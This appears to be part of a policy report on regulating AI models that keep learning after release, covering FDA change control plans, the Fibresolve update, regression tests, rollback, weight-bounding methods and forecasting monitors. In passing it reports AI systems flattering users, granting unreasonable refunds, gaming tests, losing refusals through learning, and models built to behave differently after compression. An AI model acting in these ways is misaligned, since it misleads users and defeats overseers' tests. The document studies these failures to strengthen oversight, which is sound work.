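### The three parts of a plan

Under a predetermined change control plan, a regulator approves specified future changes to a medical device in advance, along with the method for making and checking them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current edition August 2025) gives nonbinding recommendations on what a plan for an AI device should contain. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law-firm summary by Brown and Szewczyk (2025), mentions a flowchart for deciding how to handle a change.

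The first part describes the modifications. Each must be specific enough for the company to test, and the plan should state whether updates will be automatic or manual and whether every site will get the same updates. According to Paulsen, a suitable change maintains or improves safety or effectiveness and keeps the device within its intended use.

The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test the changes. It covers how the company will collect data, establish the correct diagnosis and keep test data separate from training data. It also specifies how the company will retrain the model, what will trigger an evaluation, which statistics it will use and what score the new version must reach. The protocol also describes how the company will release the update, tell users about it and monitor the device afterwards. Because the company commits to a passing score before it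 has any results, it cannot quietly lower that score if the new version performs poorly.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the company compares the device with and without each change and weighs the benefits against the risks, including unintended bias. It must also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Considering the combined effect addresses the kind of problem OpenAI described in its GPT-4o update.

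### One device and its first update

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses a lung CT scan and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the scan suggests idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Specialists consider the answer alongside other evidence before resorting to invasive tests. The FDA (2025) cleared a change plan for the device on 7 November 2025.

The plan lets Imvaria change the model's architecture, train it on new data, and add inputs other than images as long as the model still uses the scan. After any of these changes, the company must repeat the kind of statistical tests it used for the original device and show that the new version performs no worse, within a set margin.

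Imvaria needs to make a new submission if a departure from the plan is a major change in intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Offering Fibresolve for a different lung disease would presumably require one. Failing to make a required submission would break federal law.

Under separate quality rules, the manufacturer must also review, approve and document every design change, whether or not the FDA needs to see it. After the FDA approves a type of change once, the company must still approve each instance. If the same arrangement applied to the chatbot that retrains on a timer, the engineer's original decision would count as approval of the method, but last night's model would still need its own approval.

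*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, July 2026) reported on the first update. Version 2 adds a second network that uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath). If the breathing measurement is missing, the device uses version 1.

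The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the device correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of the others whom it correctly clears. For each measure, let *d* be the new version's score minus the old one's. The update counts as non-inferior if

lower confidence limit of *d* > −10 percentage points.

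Both versions also had to exceed fixed minimum scores.

| Measure | Minimum (%) | Version 1 (%) | Version 2 (%) | Difference, with 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 30 | 41.0 | 44.6 | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 80 | 86.6 | 88.0 | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, but it found only three more patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms, so the study does not show that version 2 is better. In patients with well-preserved lung function, both versions found 11.8% of cases. Imvaria's chief executive is one of the study's authors.

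The fixed minimum matters because comparing each version only with the previous one could miss a slow decline. A version must find at least 33 of these 83 patients to show at the usual 5% level that its sensitivity is above 30%. Version 1 found 34, so a version that found two fewer would have failed. A larger test set would leave more room for decline, since with enough patients even a sensitivity of 35% would pass.

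Another weakness of the test set is that its scans date from 2005 to 2018. In its *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* for the original device, the FDA cautioned that the results might not hold for newer equipment, and it required data collection after release partly for this reason. Reusing the same patients makes it easier to compare two versions, but it cannot show whether either works well with current scanners. Frequent reuse would also make the test less reliable, because a company that compared hundreds of versions on these patients would eventually choose one that scored well by chance.

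### How many devices have plans

Few makers of AI devices have used the scheme. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The share may be rising. The consultancy Innolitics, in *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), found references to plans in 12 of 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026, or 14%, though a reference may be a looser criterion than an authorised plan. The FDA's list of AI devices contained 1,614 authorisations by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

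These counts do not separate devices that update automatically from those whose makers release each version by hand. The early counts may not include any that update automatically, because the FDA had not authorised any adaptive AI device by late 2024, according to remarks by Paulsen reported in Healthcare Dive. In her presentation, Paulsen said the FDA would probably ask how specifically the maker of such a device could describe the changes, what limits would apply to the automatic updates, how the maker would monitor performance at different sites, and how the labelling would be kept up to date. So the experience with plans so far seems to come mainly from locked models that people replace occasionally.

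### Europe and China

The EU regulates medical devices under a separate law as well as the AI Act. During the negotiations over the AI Act, von Mühlenen, Haase and Doorn explained in *Europe’s Regulatory Approach to Continuous Learning AI* that the device rules have no specific provision for software that keeps learning. Under these rules, AI is certified in a fixed state. If retraining the model substantially changes the device, a notified body (an organisation authorised to certify products) has to review it.

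The AI Act's exemption resembles the American plans, but it is unclear how it fits with the device rules. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the permitted changes, and the device regulation has no direct equivalent of "substantial modification". A hospital software company could therefore describe its future updates well enough for one law and still need a notified body's review under the other. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) finds more common ground between the American and European approaches, because both let a manufacturer submit its planned changes in advance.

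China is stricter. Its regulator does not allow a device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. The regulator normally treats any change of algorithm as major, so a company that added a second network, as Imvaria did, would probably need a new review. Retraining on new data is a major change if it makes a statistically significant difference to performance. This rule seems to apply to improvements as well as declines. As a side effect, a company with a small test set is less likely to need a review, because it is less likely to detect a significant difference.

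### Criticisms of the plans

A plan can let a device keep changing without ongoing regulatory review, which the FDA regards as an advantage. *Data over dialogue* (2025) notes that critics have raised serious objections to the FDA's framework, and that the debate about adaptive medical software has largely stopped at the question of which versions to authorise.

The regulator's other powers are part of the answer. In 2019 the FDA expected manufacturers to send it periodic reports on their updates and on how devices performed in practice. It can also recall devices and require changes to them, and for these reasons *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates its ability to correct mistakes as strong. These powers help only if somebody notices a problem. Fibresolve already misses more than half of the patients with the disease in the full test, so a doctor who sees a few cases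 a month could hardly tell if an update made it miss slightly more. Detecting the decline would require regularly checking its results against confirmed diagnoses.

Critics also say the public learns too little about the plans. Eglovitch writes that about 72% of the plans in Dabek and colleagues' sample reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including a way of notifying users. Among the devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the label or instructions and 33% used messages in the software. A label is a weak remedy for update opacity, since doctors are unlikely to reread it before each use.

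The low uptake could mean that plans are too demanding. Dabek and colleagues see a missed opportunity to improve devices and suspect unidentified barriers, although companies with different levels of experience had got plans authorised. Manufacturers may also have an easier alternative in the Special 510(k), a quicker review that a company can use for changes to its own device. Innolitics counted 12 of these in the same quarter. A company that updates its software once a year may see little reason to specify its next five versions in advance.

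Using AI systems to choose the updates raises a newer difficulty. If a language model grades the candidate versions, a developer may select the one the grader scores highest instead of the one that is best for patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance calls for justified reference standards and separate test data but sets no standard for validating such a grader. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA extended its principle of independent adjudicators to language models and asked how to evaluate a supervising AI agent, but it did not say what evidence an update chosen by such a grader would need. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such update, but says that the feasibility and benefits of its proposals are untested.

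### Applying this to general-purpose models

Several features of these plans would suit any model that changes in separate steps. Before training, a developer could state what a new checkpoint may change, keep a test set out of the training process, and require each version to meet a fixed minimum as well as match its predecessor. Cursor could apply this protocol before promoting each Composer checkpoint, every five hours if necessary. It would need a steady supply of new test cases to avoid selecting checkpoints that do well only on the old ones. Requiring Cursor to record who approved each version would also make clear whether a person or a script does so.

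The greatest difficulty in applying this approach to chatbots is that they have no closed list of uses. A medical device has a stated use. Fibresolve, for example, answers one question about one kind of scan, so its maker can tell whether a planned change stays within that use. Someone might ask a chatbot about a healing scar and, a minute later, about a mole, moving from the use the FDA considered low-risk to the one it considered critical without any change in the model.

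Fibresolve's mistakes are also easy to count. Every answer is yes or no, and for 94.7% of the patients in the study, surgical tissue was available to help establish the correct diagnosis. Sensitivity and specificity therefore capture most of what could go wrong with an update, provided the test patients resemble those the device is used on. A general model has no single error rate. The same update can make it better at mathematics and more likely to help with fraud, and a regulator would learn very little from adding the two results together. For many requests, such as advice on a family quarrel, people may not agree on the correct answer.

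A company could base a plan for a general model on a list of separate measures, such as accuracy in certain subjects and the rate at which the model refuses dangerous requests. This would help with known problems but, like a provider's limits under the AI Act, it would miss anything the company had not thought to measure. The impact assessment would have the same gap.

Medical-device regulation offers little direct experience to draw on. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reported in April 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) predicts that change plans will be central to regulating medical agents that train themselves. Developers of such agents would find it harder to meet the requirement that planned changes be specific. If a model writes its own training data, its developer can describe the procedure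 and the limits on the result, but not what the model will learn.

The developer of a medical product may not control changes to the model it uses. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* points out that a change plan requires a documented process for training and updating the model, and that companies offering closed models over the internet often do not disclose theirs. A device maker that builds on such a model can promise to test every new version, but it cannot specify in advance what the other company will change.

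US medical-device manufacturers accept the work that a change plan requires because they would otherwise need a new submission for each significant change. The EU, California and New York rules for general-purpose and frontier models mostly require documentation, assessment and reporting, and none makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval before release. Cursor would therefore gain no comparable exemption by submitting a plan for Composer unless lawmakers first required approval for its updates.

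## Methods for testing and bounding a model that keeps learning

Nobody can test a version of a model that does not exist yet, so anyone who approves future versions in advance has to rely on a test that each version must pass or a limit on how far the model can change. Researchers are working on both, but most results so far come from small models or short runs.

### Tests before promotion

Programmers use regression tests to check that a new version of a program still does what the old one did. For a model, the developer gives both versions the same requests before promotion and compares the results. *RADE* (2026) recommends a permanent set of requests together with a fresh set drawn from changed conditions. It measures the change between consecutive versions as

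*D* = Pr[*g*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>t+1</sub>(*x*)],

where *g*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is the kind of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering or declining. If *D* is 2%, a reviewer can concentrate on those 2% of requests. But if the old version gave the right dose of a medicine and the new one gives the wrong dose, both have answered, and *D* does not change. *RADE* therefore pairs it with separate scoring of correctness.

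Such tests usually tolerate small losses, because random variation would otherwise block many harmless updates. These tolerances add up. Suppose a company's released model refuses 98% of dangerous test requests, and each update may lower that rate by at most 0.5 percentage points compared with the version before. The next 100 updates could all pass while refusals fell by 50 points, to 48%. At Composer's fastest pace, this would take three weeks. If *r*<sub>t</sub> is the refusal rate of version *t* and *ε* is the tolerance, the rule *r*<sub>t</sub> ≥ *r*<sub>t−1</sub> − *ε* guarantees only that after *T* updates

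*r*<sub>T</sub> ≥ *r*<sub>0</sub> − *Tε*.

The company can prevent this by also comparing every version with the released one. If it allows a total loss of two points, the version with the fifth half-point loss in a row fails the test.

Larger total losses are also easier to measure. To have an even chance of detecting a drop from 98% to 97.5% at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need to test each version on a different set of about 6,800 requests. For a drop from 98% to 96%, about 560 requests per version would be enough.

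The comparison with the previous version is still necessary. If earlier updates had raised refusals from 90% to 98%, a single update that returned them to 90% would pass a comparison with the original baseline. Changes in both directions are realistic, since *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found improvements and regressions across eight commercial and open model releases.

Limits on how far a model's output may shift have the same weakness. *MMLA* (2026) considers updates that each change the model's distribution of actions in a given situation by at most *κ*, measured as KL divergence. After *K* such updates, the probability of any action differs from the original by at most *K*√(*κ*/2). With *κ* at 0.00005, each update can shift a probability by up to half a percentage point, so after 100 updates the bound is again 50 points. *MMLA* calls such bounds conditional and notes that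 even a small change can be harmful.

A baseline eventually needs replacing, because users start asking for new things and the old test stops resembling real use. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats this replacement as a separate decision with its own audit, called a bridge test, in which the developer compares the new baseline with the old one on the same measure and the same kind of requests. Without this test, a company could move the baseline every month and lose the same 50 points in larger steps. Companies would replace a baseline far less often than they promote a version, so it may be more practical for a person to decide on each new baseline than on each new version.

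Repeated testing also makes mistakes more likely. If each of 100 tests has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, some bad updates will probably get through. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) gives the *k*-th test a share of the permitted error proportional to 1/*k*². These shares have a finite sum, so the total error can stay within a limit such as 5% even if testing never ends. The first test gets about 61% of the permitted error and the tenth gets 0.6%. The method can also give separate verdicts for different kinds of request, so that better refusals of fraud cannot hide worse refusals of malware. Losses that fall within the tolerance can still add up.

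*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) has the developer declare in advance which inputs an update may affect, then measure how often outputs change on other inputs. If each update changes the output on 0.5% of requests outside the declared set, the guaranteed limit on total change reaches 100% after about 200 updates and no longer rules anything out. Reusing test data also weakens the guarantee. Once Fibresolve has used test results to choose which update to promote, it needs fresh requests for the next test or a much stricter standard. If it reuses the same requests and always promotes one of five candidates, it has to divide the permitted error at the tenth update by nearly ten million.

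Chan (2025), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, raised the concern that a model might learn to do well on the tests themselves, particularly if the scores feed back into its training. Chan separately listed metamorphic tests among the methods that might still work for a changing model, since they are useful when the correct answers change. These tests check that a model treats related cases consistently, instead of comparing each answer with a fixed key. For instance, traffic laws may change between 2025 and 2030, but a self-driving car should follow them equally well by day and by night. Chan noted that nobody had yet applied such tests to continual learning, and did not expect them to be enough.

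### Rollback, version records and adapters

Some bad updates will pass every test, so a developer also needs a way to undo them. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o because it still had a copy. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) makes saved versions part of the learning process. A working copy of the model learns while users receive a committed version. The working copy replaces the committed one only if it scores strictly higher on recent examples that the system never uses for training. Each version keeps its own store of training data, and the system trains every candidate from scratch on that store, so an auditor can reproduce any version. Xie built and tested this with models of a few kilobytes. For a model the size of Olmo 3, retraining from scratch at every update would be far too expensive.

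Xie also found that the test for promotion can fail when the test set mixes examples from before and after a change in the world. An outdated model and an adapted one can then get the same score, so a rule that demands strict improvement blocks the adaptation indefinitely. Judging candidates only on recent examples solves this, and it makes sense for a model that predicts sales. It would be dangerous for refusals, because developers need the fixed baseline to detect a decline. Developers therefore have to decide which behaviour may change with circumstances and which must stay the same, a choice that Chan lists among the open problems.

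Restoring an old version of a model does not undo what the newer version did while it was in use, such as publishing a customer's records.

Rollback also depends on knowing which version was running, and a version name may not be enough. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o as an evaluator under the fixed name gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, averaging 1.176 on the study's scale, but eight runs with the same protocol in June all gave exactly zero. The study concludes that the model had silently changed. This is one case, and a change in the software around the model might have had the same result, but a customer could not tell which had changed. A more reliable record would include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents of the weight file, though outsiders could check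 it only if they had access to the file.

Adapters simplify rollback because deleting one customer's adapter returns that customer to exactly the tested model without affecting other customers' adapters. This is established practice, but tests of the base model do not cover its behavior with an adapter attached. SEAL taught a model new facts through adapters alone, and an adapter could weaken refusals in the same way.

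### Learning inside a released file

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, found a way for a model to learn without changing its released file or any certificate that refers to that file. Companies often compress models by storing each weight as one of 16 codes, with a scale shared by a block of weights. If three neighbouring codes stand for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, any value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2. Liu and colleagues call this interval a cell and let the weight move only within it. Training might change the weight the computer uses from 0.20 to 0.23, which still rounds to the released code.

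The weights in use are

*W* = *Ŵ* + *M* ⊙ tanh(*sBA*<sup>T</sup>).

Here *Ŵ* holds the released values, and *M* holds the distance from each value to the nearer edge of its cell, minus a small margin. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and *s* is a constant. Training adjusts only the two small matrices *A* and *B*. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no training run can push a weight out of its cell, apart from numerical error. The update is a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes for models with about 30 billion weights, and deleting it restores the released model exactly.

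The method worked on published versions of the open models Qwen3 and Gemma, which learned 83–99% of a collection of real facts. In the largest test, on a model with 27 billion weights, all 24 billion weights subject to the limit rounded back to their original codes. In each of two long runs at a smaller scale, one weight out of 1.4 billion moved outside its cell, and the check detected it.

But users get their answers from the changed weights. Liu and colleagues say that a certification of the released model's behaviour does not carry over to the updated model, and that an auditor has to rerun the tests. In one sequence of six updates, the model's score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell by 13.7 points. Changes within a cell can store a false fact as easily as a true one, and attackers have used the same rounding gaps to build models that behave differently before and after compression.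 A regulator who checked only the file's hash could therefore miss a serious drop in refusals. If the hash covered only the codes, the regulator would also miss a replacement of the scales.

Like in-cell learning, an ordinary adapter leaves the released file untouched if it is kept separate. In-cell learning has the advantage of limiting how far each weight can move. In all 16 converged runs where the team made the comparison, forcing an ordinary update into the cells reduced the damage to unrelated text. However, limiting the weights does not limit the model's behaviour, as the large effects of Astra's small edit showed.

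Repeated updates use up the room inside the cells. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, each update left about 80% of the room that remained after the previous one. The developer can restore the room by rounding the current weights into a new 4-bit file. Liu and colleagues call this a major version and the updates in between minor versions. Across five major versions, accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 0.8 points. A major version has a new hash and a definite date, so a rule could require a human decision for each one. But minor versions can also change behaviour, so they would need their own tests.

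The team builds its case from eight linked claims and leaves open the last, that a model can keep alternating between learning and renewal without limit. The scales grew by a third over nine renewals and showed no sign of levelling off. In one run with an 8-billion-weight model, recall of newly taught material fell from 76% for the first task to 38% for the sixth, although the model kept most of what it had learned earlier. Most of the experiments ran only once, and people chose every update. The team has shown that the method works for facts, but not that it works for skills or preserves safety behaviour.

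### A region of weights approved in advance

A person could also approve a whole region of possible weights. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate such regions and prove that every model inside them meets a minimum standard on an earlier task. The developer may then train on any data with any algorithm, as long as the weights stay inside. For a region *T* around the released weights, the guarantee is

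E[*φ*(*θ*′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ *δ* for every *θ*′ in *T*.

In the experiments, *φ* is 1 if the model with weights *θ*′ gives a wrong answer to input *x* and 0 if it gives the right answer *y*. The average of *φ* over the earlier task is the error rate, and *δ* is the highest acceptable error rate.

The region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. If the limits are 0.25 and 0.36 and a training step would raise the weight to 0.40, the software sets it to 0.36. The method calculates with ranges to cover every model in the box at once. An input of 2 multiplied by this weight gives a result between 0.50 and 0.72. The software passes such ranges through all the layers, then gives the right answer its lowest possible score and each wrong answer its highest. A test example counts as correct only if the right answer still scores highest. This takes at most four times as much computation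 as an ordinary run of the network.

An optimiser enlarges the box as long as the model still gets enough examples right. After the model learns a second task, the method calculates a second box, and later training has to stay where the boxes overlap. Each new task can therefore leave the model less freedom to learn.

Because the test uses a limited number of examples, *N*, the measured worst-case error has to be below *δ* by a margin of

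√(ln(1/*β*) / 2*N*),

where *β* is the accepted chance that the guarantee is false. If *β* is 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.2 points with 10,000. The examples must be independent random draws from the task, and the guarantee covers only that task. A minimum refusal rate proved on last year's dangerous requests would not apply to a new kind of attack. It is also an average, so a model inside the box could still fail badly on rare inputs.

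Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small networks or small parts of larger ones. For handwritten digits, they used a network with two convolutional layers and one further layer. For photographs, they updated only the classifier at the end of an 18-layer network. For text, they trained a single layer to recognise hate speech or sentiment from numerical summaries produced by frozen language models. The proofs gave useful minimum accuracies in these cases but did not cover changes to a language model's own weights. Ranges widen as they pass through more layers, so in a deep network the box may allow almost no change to the early layers.

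On the digits, accuracy on a second task was 20% with the basic box and 73% when the team used sample data from that task to decide which weights should remain free. This approach fits medical change plans, which must describe a modification in advance and which the paper names as a possible use. A developer who cannot say what a chatbot will learn next would probably have to accept a less useful box.

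### Mapping where learning can lead

Testing every version becomes impractical when many copies learn separately. Chan imagined each Fortune 500 company having its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study the paths that such learning can take. They wrote a position paper, so most of what follows is a proposal.

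After each exchange, the system's internal state *z* changes according to some update rule *U*:

*z*<sub>t+1</sub> = *U*(*z*<sub>t</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub>, *y*<sub>t</sub>, *r*<sub>t</sub>),

where *x* is the input, *y* the output and *r* the feedback, such as a user's correction. The state may include billions of weights, so evaluators need a summary of it, which the paper calls a behavioural profile. The profile covers capabilities, meaning what the system can do, and propensities, meaning what it tends to do. When the customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment began to grant unreasonable refunds, its propensities changed, though it may have been no more capable than before. The profile leaves out individual facts, such as a password the system has stored, and the tools it can use. Both can matter a great deal in a particular case.

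Evaluators would let many copies of a system learn over long periods of simulated use to find out which profiles it can reach. They could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the answers, or let the system choose its next task. At regular intervals they would switch off learning and run ordinary capability and safety tests. They could then estimate how often normal use leads to a bad profile and how much effort an attacker would need to cause one. The number of copies limits what they can conclude. If none of 1,000 simulated copies went wrong, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 bad copies if ten million users each had one copy.

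These runs would also supply training data for a monitor that forecasts how a copy will develop. From the copy's current state and likely inputs, the monitor might estimate the chance that the copy's refusal rate will fall below 95% within 100 sessions. The developer could then intervene before that happens. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one working example, by Bigelow and colleagues, which predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context window but does not cover lasting changes to weights.

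The paper concedes that forecasting may fail at a fundamental level because small differences between copies could grow with each update. If two copies differ by 0.001 on some measure and each update doubles the difference, they differ by about 1 after ten updates. Weather forecasts fail at long range for a similar reason, even though meteorologists understand the equations well. If learning systems behave like this, a monitor would need impossibly precise knowledge of a copy's state to make long-range forecasts.

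The test environment may also miss whole regions of behaviour. A learning system can have several attractors, which are states that it settles into from different starting points. Every simulated copy might settle into harmless habits, while an unusual series of requests leads a real copy to settle into harmful ones. No number of good runs can prove that there is no harmful attractor. An attacker would look for the requests that the evaluators had missed.

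Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems to avoid these problems. If each update halved the difference between two copies instead of doubling it, a difference of 1 would shrink to about 0.001 after ten updates, and long-range forecasts would become much easier. Developers could also stop a copy from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, or pause or reverse learning when the monitor's uncertainty is too high. Making the system curious may lead it to explore its way out of a bad attractor, but also makes its path harder to predict. These measures would all be voluntary, and the paper leaves the question of how to require them to later work.

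Pacchiardi and colleagues also argue that existing methods are not enough. Developers tune output filters to the released model, so the filters may miss new behaviour or catch it too late. Repeating a full set of tests after every step, the traditional approach to online learning, works for a system with a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general model that learns separately from each user. Evaluators already fine-tune models before release to see what they could become, but these checks don't account for what a particular copy has experienced since.

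Their weakest answer is to the objection that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both chaotic behaviour and multiple attractors. They accept that this may be true and say only experiments can settle it. If it is true, developers may have to reset each copy after a short period of learning and so lose much of the benefit of continual learning.

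## Whether human reservations can be defined for a model that keeps changing

A developer that resets each copy after a short period of learning always has a tested model to return to. If the copies keep learning, anyone who approves the model needs to know what the approval covers and when it expires. Reserving a decision for humans requires that they have something definite to decide about, at a time when a refusal still makes a difference. A frozen model meets both conditions on the day of its release, but several writers doubt that a learning model can.

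### The case that they cannot

Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown University, argues that continual learning would make a model hard to assess because it would keep changing. If a model gains abilities in use, the amount of computation used to train it becomes a poorer guide to what it can do, and legal thresholds based on that amount become less reliable. Audits lose value for the same reason. An auditor can measure how much a model helps with biological weapons on the day of the test, but a university laboratory might then use it for a year in ways that add to its abilities.

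His other argument is that learning in use would pass some control over models from laboratories to customers who know much less about them. At present the laboratories that understand models best also decide what goes into them, which makes them the natural ones to regulate. Suppose a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, and a software company then adapts the model for insurers. Over time, an insurance agent using the product unintentionally teaches it to discriminate again. The agent caused the harm but had little chance of recognising the risk. Some policy writers would rather regulate AI companies than models, but their rules would also work poorly here because they focus on what a company does before its customers' copies begin to change.

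Wilf-Townsend calls his predictions speculative and accepts that learning in use may amount to little more than a better memory. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how such learning could go wrong without anyone intending harm. Users of a coding assistant sometimes object when it refuses a request, and many of them are security professionals with good reason to ask. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it learns that people who object are usually honest. After thousands of conversations, it gives in more easily to everyone, including dishonest people. Nothing marks when the assistant becomes a new version, whether after one million conversations or ten million.

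Arthur Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue more broadly against relying on rules about models. A developer can test a model before release, but others may later make it more capable without improving the model itself. They can let it compute for longer on each answer, or give it tools or restricted material such as classified data. In one example, a new way of using extra computation while answering let an open model with 4 billion weights perform as well as larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. To predict such gains, a developer would have to anticipate every tool and technique that anyone might apply. Goemans and colleagues expect continual learning to worsen the problem, since a model could become unsafe by learning from poisoned data or by losing its safety training.

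If Wilf-Townsend and Goemans and colleagues are right, a test of the released model is incomplete when it is run and later goes out of date. Both are good reasons to distrust an approval that covers only the released weights, but there may still be other things for people to approve. Goemans and colleagues want rules for systems, companies, agents and cloud services in addition to rules for models. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from lighter rules on models, yet they don't ask for any. They also concede that the most impressive gains of this kind have come from systems built on frontier or near-frontier models, so the underlying model still matters a great deal.

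### What developers still control

So far, models have changed in discrete updates, even at Cursor, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative accepts that an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next update. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that companies will use models that can change without limit mostly internally. They would release snapshots to the public about as often as they could test them thoroughly.

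That expectation depends on competition and regulation. The post also predicts that open models with unlimited learning will appear once the technique is common. If those models are much more capable, companies may feel they have to offer unlimited learning too. Developers could therefore abandon checkpoints, so a rule that relies on them should also require them.

Developers also decide whether and how their models learn. A company can switch learning off, restrict it to written notes, exclude certain conversations or limit how far a copy may diverge from the version it tested. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might focus on these choices. According to the forum post, what matters most is whether changes are bounded and whether people can read them, as they can with written notes. For models that learn by changing their weights, the post suggests adding a little training in good conduct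 each day before the model is used again.

But a developer who controls how a model learns may still not control what it learns. In ordinary post-training, the developer chooses the training tasks. A model that learns on the job learns whatever the job rewards. The forum post compares such a model to people paid by the hour who become less honest about their time. Composer learned to make invalid tool calls even though Cursor controlled every part of the learning process.

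A developer cannot lock only the parts of a model responsible for safety behaviour, because its skills and its refusals share the same weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests building models with a stable part for safety behaviour and a changeable part for learning, though it says none of its proposals is fully developed.

### Whether a frozen model is safer

The argument so far assumes that a fixed model is a safe starting point. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) dispute this in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, writing that fixed policies (unchanging rules by which a system chooses its actions) are "not a viably safer alternative".

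Their claim concerns what they call measurable deployment, where the world is too complex for the system ever to find the best possible policy, but the system still receives a reward that indicates how well it is doing. The world also keeps changing, partly because of the system's own actions, and people change their goals. A fixed policy therefore gets worse until somebody notices and retrains it, and then the decline starts again. In a simulation of a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, a controller with fixed behaviour eventually fails, while one that keeps learning adjusts to the extra friction.

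Besides Cursor Tab, the main example Behdin and colleagues give is Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers with passengers using a system that learned from the results of its own matches. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. The researchers do not want every system to learn, since a program that has already solved checkers, for example, gains nothing from more practice.

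The argument is persuasive for Lyft because a completed ride is close to what the company wants, and a badly chosen driver delays someone by only a few minutes. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable reward, and the user ratings used in OpenAI's GPT-4o update probably encouraged flattery. Behdin and colleagues limit their position to cases where the reward "exists and can be trusted", so it does not yet apply to most of what a chatbot does.

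Their evidence is also about performance. Lyft measured rides and revenue, and Cursor measured accepted suggestions. Neither result shows whether a model that learns from use keeps refusing dangerous requests. In most of the experiments that did measure refusals, further learning weakened them.

A frozen chatbot deteriorates in some ways. It will not know about last week's drug recall, and attackers will find new ways round its refusals. A developer that could retrain it quickly after each new attack would have a safety advantage. But this is a reason for fast updates that people choose, whereas in Behdin and colleagues' ideal system the learner decides when and how to change, "without human intervention". They regard the wait for people to act as a source of danger, which is reasonable for a robot exploring another planet, but developers use that wait to test a general-purpose model.

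Bakman and colleagues prove that testing cannot guarantee a model's behaviour after an update. This is a further reason to prefer a fixed model, since each update brings new uncertainty about how the model will behave. A developer that updates twice a year takes this risk twice, while one that updates every two hours takes it thousands of times a year. Even Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves. But they also tell engineers to stop treating checkpoints as separate versions, which is hard to reconcile with keeping one to fall back on.

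### Four places to attach a reservation

A rule can reserve decisions about a learning model for people in four obvious ways. It can require a person's permission to begin a training run, or a person's signature on each new checkpoint before users receive it. It can also require a person to decide whenever a measured capability or behaviour crosses a threshold, such as when refusals fall below 96%. Finally, it can let people keep authority over the learning process, so that they decide what data it admits, what it rewards and what the developer may promote.

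The table tests each of these against six kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Start of training | Version | Measured capability or behaviour | Authority over the learning process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded test-time update | Fails: every question starts a run | Fails: the version lasts for one answer | Works on average: testers can try the procedure on many inputs | Works: people set the procedure and require the reset |
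| Memory file | Fails: no training takes place | Fails if it identifies only the weights | Works if testers load the notes | Works if it extends to notes |
| Per-user adapter | Partly: there are too many runs to approve | Partly: there are too many versions to approve | Partly: people can test only a sample closely | Works on the developer's servers |
| Two-hourly shared update | Partly: nobody can foresee the result | Works, but takes many hours of review | Works for whatever the tests cover | Works |
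| Self-edit | Partly: the model may have started the run | Works if the edit waits for promotion | Partly: unreliable if the model writes the tests | Works if people keep control of reward and promotion |
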